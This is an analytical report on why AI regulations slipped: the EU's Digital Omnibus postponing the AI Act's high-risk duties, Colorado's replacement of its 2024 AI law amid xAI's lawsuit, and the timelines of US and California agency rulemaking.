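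CEN and CENELEC had clearly missed the deadline by September 2025. It is less certain that the other condition was met, because they were promising the standards for late 2026 and the Commission could hardly claim that nothing was coming while it was helping to speed up the work. The Commission had also delayed its own access to the fallback when it replaced the request, which moved the deadline from April to August 2025. At the new deadline, 336 days remained before the original start of the Annex III duties.

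The Commission would also have faced practical obstacles in writing its own text. It would have had to work through the same technical questions as JTC 21 with far fewer people. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, and two of them were less active than the rest. The Commission would also have had to consult the Act's advisory forum, which did not yet exist in June 2025. CEN and CENELEC's experts might have had less reason to finish their drafts if the Commission was writing a rival text.

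These reasons explain why the Commission did not write a full set of common specifications, but they explain less well why it proposed to change the dates rather than write a limited set. The Commission had reviewed every draft standard in February 2025, so it knew which were usable. It could have issued a temporary text based on one of the more advanced drafts, such as the one on quality management, for companies to use until the standard was ready.

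### Late guidelines and late authorities

A company has to know whether its system is high-risk before it needs a standard. Annex III lists the high-risk areas, but Article 6 exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A tool that converts job applications into a common format is probably exempt, but one that ranks the applicants is not. Many products fall in between, such as a tool that summarises each application for a recruiter.

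The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed this date and then a later one, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU Commission Delays Critical AI Act High-Risk System Guidance for Second Time*. In *EU AI Act* (2026), the law firm Arthur Cox still described the guidelines as a draft on 17 June, 135 days after the legal deadline and only about six weeks before the original start date. Guidelines are easier to write than a standard because the Commission controls the text and doesn't need national standards bodies to agree, so this delay is harder to excuse.

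Most member states were also late, missing the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. By mid-June 2026 the choice was clear in only nine of the 27. Ireland had published plans for a central AI Office but aimed to have it running only by 1 August 2026, one day before the original start date.

These gaps affect the certification of high-risk systems as well as punishment, because each state must also name an authority to approve and supervise the outside bodies that certify some of them. Without harmonised standards to follow, a provider of biometric systems would have needed one of those bodies before it could sell its product. It could have used a body in another member state, but there might have been few to choose from because so many states were behind schedule.

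## The Digital Omnibus: postponing rules by amending the law

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by amending the AI Act. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the postponed duties would have applied. An omnibus is a single act that makes many changes to existing law. This one delayed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products (Annex I) by 12 months. It also added new bans that companies had to obey within about four months.

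| Duty | Original date | Date after the amendment | Original lag to duty (days) | New lag to duty (days) | Slippage (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 751 | 1,238 | 487 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 1,116 | 1,482 | 366 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 751 | 873 | 122 |
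| New bans on sexual and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | None | 131 | 0 |

The lags in the first three rows are measured from the AI Act's publication in July 2024, and the lag for the new bans from publication of the 2026 act. Market surveillance powers began on 2 August 2026, so authorities can enforce each of these duties from the day it applies, if the member state has appointed them by then.

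### Eight months from proposal to publication

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, 256 days before the high-risk duties were due to start. It combined new dates with changes to staff training, the use of sensitive data, registration and supervision, so the legislators had to agree on all of them before any could become law. Caroli (2025), who had worked on the AI Act negotiations for the Parliament, estimated in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that a "quick fix" changing only the dates could pass in as little as a couple of months.

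The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026, and the Parliament's two lead committees adopted theirs five days later by 101 votes to 9, according to Niestadt's briefing for the Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Both positions set the same dates for the high-risk rules. The two sides still failed to reach a deal in April because they disagreed about products that EU safety laws already cover, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reported. They reached a deal in early May.

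The Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Their presidents signed it on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. The act dates the Council's decision to 29 June, although one briefing from the Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the date of adoption.

The new dates therefore became law 128 days after both sides had accepted them. This makes Caroli's quick fix look realistic, since the dates did not hold up the deal.

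The compromise that ended the dispute over products makes the Annex I date less certain for machinery. The AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, AI in machinery could be without those requirements after the AI Act's date has passed.

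### Why the start date is fixed

The European Commission's original proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have tied the start of the duties to whether companies had the means to comply. The Commission would have issued a decision once adequate support was available, such as harmonised standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. The duties would have applied six months after that decision for Annex III systems and 12 months after it for Annex I systems. Even without a decision, they would have applied from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

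For example, a decision on 1 February 2027 would have started the Annex III duties on 1 August 2027. A decision on or after 2 June 2027 would not have brought those duties forward, because the final date would have arrived by the time the six months ended.

The legislators dropped this mechanism and kept the final dates, so companies got the longest wait the Commission had proposed. The main argument for fixed dates was predictability, because a company cannot easily plan a product around a decision that might come at any time and leave it six months to comply. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of governments' comments, Ireland called fixed dates essential for legal certainty, and Denmark also supported them.

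Companies help to write the standards, and Caroli pointed out that the link would also have given a company wanting more time a reason to slow the work down. With a fixed date, the same company gains nothing from late standards, since it has to comply without them.

Businesses disagreed about when the duties should start. According to Niestadt, CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the duties to wait for standards and guidance. Two telecoms associations wanted them to start a full year after the standards were in place. A small firm has more to lose from a fixed date because it is less able to pay for its own legal and technical analysis if no standard exists by then.

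Dropping the link probably did not delay the obligations much. If the risk management standard moved at the pace of EN 18286, the first finished standard, the Commission would cite it around August 2027, too late for a decision that could have brought the Annex III date forward. The Commission could still have decided that guidelines alone were enough, so an earlier start was unlikely but possible.

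The larger risk is that the duties will start before the standards are ready. The preamble calls for the Commission to have support ready "in due time", but the duties start whether or not it does. Denmark had asked for guidance on the high-risk requirements at least six months before they apply. The final act sets a deadline of 2 September 2027 for guidance on monitoring products after sale, only three months before the Annex III duties begin.

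The Digital Omnibus sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the AI Act fits with other product laws for Annex I products. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026), the Commission said it was "deeply concerned" about this deadline, arguing that finishing the guidelines a year before the duties apply could make them less reliable. But companies need that year to redesign products, so guidelines published just before the duties apply would be of little use to them.

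### Preparing while the date was uncertain

Until the amending act entered into force, the legal start date for Annex III systems was still 2 August 2026. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* warned that the original timetable would apply if legislators missed that date. Caroli described a more awkward outcome, in which the duties would start in August and stop a few months later when the amendment passed.

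A company could keep preparing and perhaps spend money more than a year too early on requirements that still had no standards, or it could stop and risk breaking the law in August. In *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), the law firm William Fry advised companies to keep preparing, since nobody knew whether the proposal would pass. The choice was particularly hard for makers of biometric systems, who would also have needed time for an outside body to certify any product launched that autumn.

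The uncertainty shrank as the law progressed. After March, companies knew which dates both legislators wanted, and after the June votes only formalities remained. But Finland had told the Council in February that companies needed notice well before August, and the final text came out nine days before the original date. By then, a cautious company that had followed its lawyers' advice had already paid for most of the preparation that the act was meant to let it postpone.

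### How one sale can exempt a whole product line

For many products, the delay will last beyond the new dates because the legacy rule exempts older high-risk systems until their design changes significantly. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), signed in July, a maker that has lawfully sold or put into use one unit in the EU before the duties start can keep selling identical units without new certification.

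Suppose that in November 2027 a company sells the first licence for a program that ranks job applicants. It can sell the unchanged program to any number of employers without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a rival that launches a similar program in January 2028 has to meet all of them. If the company first significantly changes the design on 2 December 2031, the requirements will start to apply to its program 2,699 days after the AI Act was published, more than twice the official lag of 1,238 days.

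The postponement also enlarged the exempt group. Under the 2024 text, a program first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply from the start, because the exemption covered only systems on the market before 2 August 2026. Annex III systems of every type launched in the 16 months after that date can now qualify. For those products, the slippage could be much longer than 487 days and has no fixed limit.

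How much this matters depends on how often a product changes. Many software companies update their products every few weeks and may soon lose the exemption, though the act does not say whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change. The maker of a stable product, such as a credit-scoring model that banks use for years, could keep the exemption for a long time and would have a reason to avoid improvements that might end it.

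Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. That is 2,212 days, or just over six years, after the AI Act was published. A welfare office that buys a system in 2027 to assess benefit claims will have to make it comply by that date. An exempt system that a private employer or bank uses to assess people has no such deadline.

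### The rules that came quickly

The same act shows that the EU can set short deadlines. It bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Neither ban was in the Commission's proposal. Spain pushed for the change in early 2026, and the Council included it in its March position. The bans applied from 2 December, 131 days after publication. The AI Act's original bans applied 205 days after publication, and authorities could enforce them only after 751 days.

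The bans cover general image generators as well as apps built for this purpose. A provider breaks the law if its generator can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which could include filtering requests and outputs or removing certain images from the training data. An organisation that uses a system breaks the ban only if it makes the forbidden material with it.

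Finland had warned that adding bans would push adoption closer to August, and Belgium had said the bans should not delay the rest of the omnibus. The bans do not seem to have caused a delay, since the April talks failed over products.

"Reasonable and adequate" is about as vague as the "appropriate" accuracy that the AI Act requires of high-risk systems. Yet the legislators treated missing standards as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules but not the bans. The difference is partly justified, because a provider can obey the bans by blocking one kind of output or removing a feature, while a high-risk provider has to test and document a whole product. Still, the bans show that the EU is willing to enforce a broadly worded duty without a standard when it considers the harm urgent.

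Providers of AI generators also have to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems produce, so that others can detect that AI made them. New generators had to do this from 2 August 2026, the date originally set by the AI Act. Generators already on the market had until 2 December. The Commission and the Council had wanted to give them six months, the Parliament's committees had wanted three, and CCIA Europe had asked for a year. The Council's announcement of the final vote describes the agreed period as three months, but the amending act gives four. Belgium voted for the act but regretted even this delay, because deepfakes can do harm in the meantime.

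The exemption for older generators ended on a fixed date, unlike the one for private high-risk systems, so a company could not keep a generator with unmarked output on the market by leaving its design unchanged.

The AI Act also requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice on marking and detecting AI-generated content. As with the code for general-purpose models, a marking code gives no presumption of conformity, and the Commission can no longer approve it through an implementing act. The preamble gives the codes' "limited legal effect" as the reason for removing that power.

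### Was the postponement justified?

According to the preamble, delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities could have raised compliance costs too much to justify keeping the original date. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save companies between €68 million and €204 million a year in administrative costs, according to Niestadt. It did not carry out an impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical and saw "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". That argument was weak, because the legislators later chose a different option, fixed dates, and could also have amended the timetable separately. An assessment could also have compared the savings with the harm to people whom untested systems might treat unfairly.

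Of the two official reasons for the delay, the late appointment of national authorities is legally more serious. As Caroli noted, the law can apply without standards but not without an authority to enforce it. Hanane Taidi, who heads the trade association for certification bodies, added in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that these bodies also depend on the national authorities being in place. But the member states were responsible for appointing the authorities, and their governments voted in the Council for a delay that was partly due to their own lateness. Ireland supported considering a German suggestion to extend the deadline for naming authorities or to pause legal action against states that had missed it. The final act did not change that deadline.

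Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU mainly gained time. Raposo considers the high-risk rules too demanding and thinks their main problems are in the design. The standards have to work for fields as different as healthcare and policing, few bodies can certify a product under several laws at once, and supervisors' roles overlap. On this view, companies that are confused in 2026 may be no clearer about the rules at the end of 2027.

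This is only partly right. More time helps with unfinished standards, and the Commission cited the first standard less than three months after the act entered into force. The act also changed some of the design, such as by letting bodies that want to certify products under several laws submit a single application. But more time will not make a general standard suit both a hospital and a police force, and Raposo is right that the act does little about that.

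Civil society groups object for nearly the opposite reason. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* presents a joint analysis by nine organisations, including Amnesty International and European Digital Rights. They argue that companies and public bodies already use AI in hiring, health, policing and migration, so a delay leaves the people affected without safeguards. They would have preferred the EU to spend the time on guidance, resources and standards.

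Supporters of the delay can reply that the safeguards would have been weak in August 2026. Most member states had not clearly settled who would enforce them, and companies would have had to guess what many of the requirements meant. This is a good argument for some delay, but not for delaying every requirement by the same 16 months. The duties to keep records, give users information and assign people to oversee a system depend less on technical thresholds than the duty to be accurate does. Legislators could have started these three duties earlier and postponed only the requirements that most needed standards. A partial start would have been more complicated for companies, but it would have given affected people some protection sooner.

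The groups also warn that reopening laws before they apply sets a precedent that lets powerful companies treat implementation as a second chance to weaken them. Before the omnibus, the EU had already postponed other product rules, including those for medical devices, but the omnibus makes the next deadline less believable. The preamble relies on the Commission to avoid further delays by having support for companies ready in time. If the main standards are still missing in autumn 2027, companies will be able to ask for another postponement with the same argument that worked in 2026.

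## Colorado: a law replaced before it applied

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205, the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, on 17 May 2024, but companies never had to obey it. Colorado postponed the law twice and, the second time, also replaced much of its content, whereas the EU kept most of the content of its comparable high-risk rules when it postponed them. Colorado's replacement law, Senate Bill 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027.

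| Legal step | Date of application | Days after the 2024 signature | Slippage (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 law as signed | 1 February 2026 | 625 | 0 |
| Special session, August 2025 | 30 June 2026 | 774 | 149 |
| Replacement law, May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 959 | 334 |

The replacement law, signed on 14 May 2026, gave companies only 232 days to prepare for the new duties. People in Colorado will have waited 959 days for a rule of this kind to apply, counting from when the state first adopted one.

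### Doubts from the start

The 2024 law covered AI systems that play a substantial part in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, loans, housing or health care. Its structure came from the EU's AI Act, according to *Colorado's AI Reset* (Priebe and Riley, 2026).

Polis signed the bill with "reservations" about its effect on the industry. Four weeks later, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise the law. In May 2025, Polis and Weiser joined other Colorado politicians in asking the legislature to delay it until January 2027. That August, Weiser called the law "really problematic". xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) collects these statements.

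Polis called a special session for the same month, partly to amend the law. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*, lawmakers could not agree on the substance, so they only delayed the law's effective date by five months. That autumn, Polis convened a working group, which published a draft replacement on 17 March 2026. The draft dropped bias audits and detailed mitigation plans and relied on notices to consumers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

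### The lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026, 23 days after the working group published its draft and 82 days before the law was due to apply. xAI expected to face the law's duties and penalties of up to $20,000 per violation because it develops the chatbot Grok, which employers can use to screen applicants.

xAI made four constitutional arguments. Two of them concerned the law's definition of "algorithmic discrimination", which covered unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour a person or group but exempted uses meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that the law would force it to change Grok's output to match the state's views, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It also argued that the exemption favoured some groups over others, contrary to the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

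xAI, which has no office in Colorado, also objected that the state was regulating work done outside its borders whenever a system affected a Colorado resident. It also called terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" too vague, because the legislature had left the attorney general to clarify them.

The speech argument seems stronger for a chatbot's general answers than for a score that helps decide who gets a loan. No court has ruled on any of the four.

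On 24 April, the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, in an order that cited Colorado's law as an example of what was wrong with such laws. The department set up the task force on 9 January 2026, and Priebe and Riley describe the Colorado case as its first visible action.

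### Why the state agreed to a stay

Colorado never argued for the law in court. On the day the Justice Department intervened, all three parties asked the court to pause the case because the legislature might soon replace the law. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes their joint motion, in which Weiser also said he would not write rules until the legislative session ended and would not enforce the law until the rules were finished.

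A magistrate judge granted the stay on 27 April, a court order that paused both the lawsuit's deadlines and the state's enforcement. For a preliminary injunction, by contrast, a court has to consider whether the challenger is likely to win. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) weighs the cost and efficiency of a pause and does not discuss the Constitution. News reports that a judge had "blocked" the law were accurate about the effect but could give the impression that xAI had won the argument.

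Brett Shumate, a Justice Department official, said Colorado had "immediately caved", according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law*. That is a little unfair for the 2024 law, because Weiser would have had to defend a statute he wanted to change, and the legislature would probably have repealed it before the court reached a judgment.

Weiser also agreed to hold off enforcing any replacement enacted in the same session, although none had yet been introduced. Under the order, he may not even start an investigation into breaches that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a future xAI motion for an injunction. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes this as an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order protects every company.

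Minnesota, unlike Colorado, fought xAI's challenge. xAI sued there on 27 July 2026, days before a ban on "nudification" technology took effect. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department again supported the company. On 4 September, the court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. In Colorado, it sued much further ahead of the law's start date, so a contested motion there might have gone better for it. Still, the Colorado delay came from the state's consent, and the Minnesota case shows that a lawsuit alone may not be enough to stop a law.

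### What changed in the law

Rodriguez also sponsored the replacement. Lawmakers introduced it on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it 13 days later, 47 days before the 2024 law would have applied.

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | No AI-specific duty, but existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| Internal checks | Impact assessments and a risk management programme | None |
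| Reports to the attorney general | Required for discrimination risks | None |
| Notice that AI is in use | Required | Required |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, data sources and the AI's contribution | Plain-language account of the AI's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of data and human review | Required | Required |
| Firms with fewer than 50 full-time staff | Exemption | No exemption |

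The new law kept most of the 2024 law's consumer-facing provisions but removed most of the internal duties it placed on companies. McDermott's comparison shows that the 2024 law already included notice, explanation, correction and human review, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* describes the consumer rights as new.

Suppose an employer's software systematically ranks older applicants too low. The 2024 law would have required the employer to look for and manage this risk. Under the 2026 law, the employer must tell applicants about the software, explain its role to those it rejects, and keep records for three years. Rejected applicants can correct wrong personal data, though not the score itself. Where commercially reasonable, they can also request a review by a trained person who has the power to change the decision. But applicants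 see only their own decisions, so they will rarely be able to tell that the software ranks older people too low.

Existing law still prohibits discrimination. The 2026 law divides liability by fault between the software's developer and the company that used it. This can help a victim who suspects discrimination and sues, but it does not require anyone to test for it in advance.

### Does 1 January 2027 still hold?

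The law's effective date of 1 January was still in place on 20 November 2026, when *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) called it the start of the compliance era for automated decisions. The stay restrains only the attorney general, so companies must obey the law from that date even though nobody can yet punish a breach.

The law requires the attorney general to write rules before that date on what companies must tell people after an adverse decision. Weiser's office filed a draft on 11 August, 89 days after the law was signed, opening the formal public comment period. In *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office promised a revised draft by 23 September, but released it on 6 October. The public hearing took place on 26 October, and the office had apparently not adopted final rules by early December.

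Companies therefore have a few weeks at most to work from the final text, and some do not yet know whether the law covers them. The law applies only if a tool "materially influences" a decision. The October draft presumes such influence whenever a human reviewer saw the tool's output about a person and reached a matching decision, though a company can show that the reviewer judged independently. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses agreement with influence. At the hearing, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, complained that many of the rules would still let companies that use these tools avoid responsibility.

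The Chamber wants the duties in the rules to start at least 12 months after the final text. Weiser has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objects that such a promise is not binding. Whether to keep it will soon be up to Jena Griswold, who won the election for attorney general in November, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*, and takes over in January.

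The stay gives companies a firmer grace period than Weiser's promise does. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended. How long the suspension lasts depends on when xAI has to file its motion, and lawyers read the order differently on that point. Davis Wright Tremaine counted 28 days from the new law's signature, giving a deadline of 11 June 2026, while McDermott counted from the adoption of final rules. McDermott's reading better fits the order, which refers to "final adoption of rulemaking". It also matches Weiser's statement that he would not enforce anything before the rules were finished.

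On that reading, late rules also delay enforcement. If the attorney general adopts them on 31 December, xAI has until 28 January 2027 to file. The Minnesota court took 37 days to decide on xAI's request, and at the same pace the Colorado court would rule on 6 March. The attorney general could then enforce the law only against breaches committed from 21 March, 311 days after the 2026 signature and 1,038 days after the 2024 one. The court could easily take longer, and the order sets no end date if xAI never files. Even after the stay ends, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a correctable breach, unless the breach was knowing or repeated.

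xAI may also have less to argue about. The new law drops the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exemption, which were central to its case. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) suggests that some or all of the claims may now be moot. The arguments about vague terms and out-of-state companies could survive in some form, and McDermott expected both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law.

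### Did the lawsuit cause the rewrite?

Most of the evidence suggests that Colorado's own politics led to the law's replacement. The state's leaders promised in June 2024 to revise the law, and the working group published the main changes before xAI sued. The final effective date also matches the one Polis and Weiser requested in May 2025. In late April, Representative Brianna Titone, who co-sponsored the 2024 law, told Bloomberg Government that she expected a rewrite before 30 June and that Colorado often passes complex bills at the end of a session.

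Federal pressure is harder to rule out as a cause than the lawsuit, because the executive order came three months before the working group's draft. Priebe and Riley point out that the legislature removed the same provisions that the order had criticised most directly. However, businesses had objected to these provisions since 2024, so the overlap doesn't show that the order caused their removal. The two lawyers conclude that business pressure and the working group shaped the content, while the federal threat affected the speed. This seems right, though the approaching June date would have forced a quick vote anyway.

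Federal pressure might also explain why lawmakers agreed in 2026 after failing twice in 2025. But they also had a negotiated draft in 2026, which the governor's office said both industry and consumer advocates broadly supported. The lawsuit's clearest separate effect is the stay, which may leave the new law unenforceable for months. Repealing the old law did not end federal objections to it. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a July federal proposal aimed at state AI laws still cited the repealed law.

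### Repair or loss

Polis and many businesses saw the delays as time to fix a bad law. Polis had called the 2024 version a "complex compliance regime" and feared that different rules in every state would hold back innovation. On this view, it would have been wasteful to make companies build risk programmes that the legislature was about to abolish.

EPIC believes repeated delay stripped the law of its main protections, including the duty of care, risk programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. It notes that the new law exempts many of the organisations likely to use these tools. EPIC also objects that individuals cannot sue under the new law, though they could not sue under the old one either.

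EPIC has the better case on the law's content. A simpler law could have kept a short impact assessment for the riskiest uses, such as hiring and lending, so removing every internal check went further than the complaint about complexity required. Polis's reading is more convincing on the date, because by spring 2026 the state had written no rules and its chief enforcer did not want to apply the law as it stood.

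The August 2025 postponement probably mattered more than it seemed. If the original date had held, the law would have been in force for 102 days when Polis signed its replacement. Some companies would have finished their first impact assessments, and lawmakers could have checked what the assessments cost and whether they uncovered any discrimination. The legislature removed the requirement without any evidence of how it worked in practice.

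## Agency rulemaking in the United States

Colorado's 2024 law set out duties in the statute itself, so companies could begin preparing before the attorney general finished writing rules. Many American statutes instead tell an agency to regulate a subject, and companies have no new obligations until the agency finishes a rule. Presidential executive orders usually have the same limit, because they instruct federal agencies and leave it to the agencies to bind companies.

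Gersen and O'Connell (*Deadlines in Administrative Law*, 2008) explain that Congress delegates because agencies have better information and more expertise. Congress can rarely specify the content of a rule in advance, so it controls the procedure or the timing instead. Agencies do not always use the powers they are given. Yackee and Yackee linked federal statutes to the rules that agencies produced over 40 years and found that only about four in ten authorisations to regulate led to a binding rule. Some of the rest allowed the agency to make a rule but did not require it to.

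### From draft to binding rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic rulemaking procedure, known as notice and comment. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes how it works in practice. An agency gathers information, decides whether it needs a rule and drafts one. It must also study the rule's effects, for example on small businesses. If the rule could affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, it is "economically significant", and most agencies must also compare its costs and benefits.

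The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) then reviews important drafts, generally within 90 days. Independent commissions such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to be exempt, but an executive order of February 2025 requires them to submit important drafts too. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites public comments. It must consider the comments and either change the text or answer the objections in the final rule. OIRA reviews important rules again before final publication.

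The final rule sets an effective date and sometimes a later compliance date. Opponents can still sue, and OIRA officials told GAO that a rulemaking under legal challenge may not have "ended" with publication.

A company that starts work from a proposed rule risks preparing for obligations that the agency later changes or drops. An analysis on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog compared hundreds of proposed rules from 2016 to 2026 with their final versions, sentence by sentence. Agencies dropped most of the proposed obligations entirely and left only about a third unchanged.

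Agencies can also issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before they collect public comments. The Administrative Procedure Act allows this when an agency has good cause to skip the usual notice, and it exempts rules on military or foreign affairs from the notice requirement. GAO (2026) identified 116 major interim final rules between January 2013 and January 2025, so this option is far from routine for major rules.

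### How long federal rules take

GAO's 2009 review covered 16 major or otherwise significant rules that four agencies completed between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took just over four years on average from the start of work to the final rule, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The average was just over one year for the SEC's four rules, just over three years for the Department of Transportation's, five and a half for the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA), and seven for the Food and Drug Administration's.

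GAO picked the rules at random within those agencies but warned that they do not represent all federal rules. The sample also contains only finished rules, so it leaves out abandoned ones. Size explained little of the variation in how long rules took, since some smaller rules took as long as major ones. Officials said that rules on new or complex subjects usually take longer, and that a deadline or pressure from management can speed a rule up.

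Larger datasets give shorter times. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found a median of 401 days from the first notice to the final rule, and 167 rulemakings, or 46.3%, took less than a year from the proposal. It concluded that long delays are a problem at certain agencies, not across the whole government. *Unsafe Delays* (2016), by Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stronger regulation, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from more than 20 years of the government's regulatory agendas. Economically significant rules completed in 2015 had taken an average of 3.4 years, and those completed in 2016 before the report's publication had taken 3.8. The usual average was 2.4 years, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016).

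These results conflict less than they seem to because Cato measures only from the proposal. For most of GAO's 16 rules, the work before the proposal took at least as long as the work after it. Doubling Cato's 401 days to account for this gives about 2.2 years, close to Public Citizen's usual average. It is therefore reasonable to expect an important federal rule to take two to four years, not counting any time companies get to comply.

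### Deadlines that agencies miss

Congress can set a deadline for a rule, but it seldom does. Gersen and O'Connell found one in around 8% of rulemakings, as Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, reports. Where deadlines exist, agencies miss most of them. R Street Institute's *Federal agency compliance with congressional regulatory deadlines* and Wu bring together several counts:

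| Sample | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemakings with a statutory deadline | 386 days late on average, and 508 for significant actions | Wu, from Gersen and O'Connell |
| 338 actions that the Clean Air Act required of the EPA | 256 late (76%) | Wu, from a 2005 GAO report |
| 159 regulations with deadlines in 2011 | 78% late | R Street Institute, from Public Citizen |
| Federal deadlines, 1995 to 2014 | More than 1,400 missed, with under half met | R Street Institute |

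A missed deadline has few automatic consequences. The agency keeps its power to write the rule, and someone affected by the delay usually has to sue to force it to act. If Congress set no date, the agency only has to act "within a reasonable time", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. If Congress did set a date, some courts automatically order a late agency to act, while others treat the missed deadline as just one factor to weigh (Sylvester, 2024). Agencies take deadlines set by judges more seriously and meet nearly 80% of them, by R Street Institute's count.

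Congress is partly responsible for the delays. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required agencies to write more than 400 rules within a year, according to Wu, and by May 2023 they had written only 224. Deadlines make agencies faster, but Gersen and O'Connell call the effect modest. They also found that agencies under a deadline are more likely to use interim final rules, so part of the time saved may come from postponing public comment.

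### California's rules on automated decisions

State agencies follow similar procedures, and California has completed a long rulemaking on AI. On 3 November 2020, its voters approved Proposition 24, which strengthened the state's privacy law and created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA). The measure told the agency to write rules on automated decision-making, among other subjects, and set 1 July 2022 as the deadline for final rules. Most of the later dates come from the agency's own record, CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*:

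| Step | Date | Days after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for final rules | 1 July 2022 | 605 |
| Invitation for preliminary comments | 10 February 2023 | 829 |
| First draft | 27 November 2023 | 1,119 |
| Formal proposal | 22 November 2024 | 1,480 |
| Revised proposal | 9 May 2025 | 1,648 |
| Adoption by the agency's board | 24 July 2025 | 1,724 |
| Approval by the Office of Administrative Law | 22 September 2025 | 1,784 |
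| Rules take effect | 1 January 2026 | 1,885 |
| Automated-decision duties apply | 1 January 2027 | 2,250 |

The first draft's date comes from Digital Policy Alert. It also dates the approval to 23 September 2025, the day the agency announced the approval. Baker McKenzie (2025) writes that the agency proposed the rules in early 2023, but the agency had only invited comments then.

The final approval came 1,179 days after the deadline. This is the best available measure of slippage because Proposition 24 set no separate start date for the automated-decision duties. The duties begin 2,250 days, more than six years, after voters made the mandate law, but only 466 days after the rules were approved. The shorter count looks like an ordinary transition period, but it leaves out most of the wait, which took place before the rules existed.

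About two thirds of the delay, 1,480 days, came before the formal proposal, so notice and comment was not the main cause. The formal procedure, from proposal to approval, took 304 days, even though the agency extended the first comment period, added a hearing and took comments on a revised text. The agency was new and had to find staff before it could write anything, which probably explains part of the slow start but not the 361 days between the first draft and the formal proposal. The agency held three public sessions on its drafts during those 361 days, in May 2024, and took comments again once the formal procedure began.

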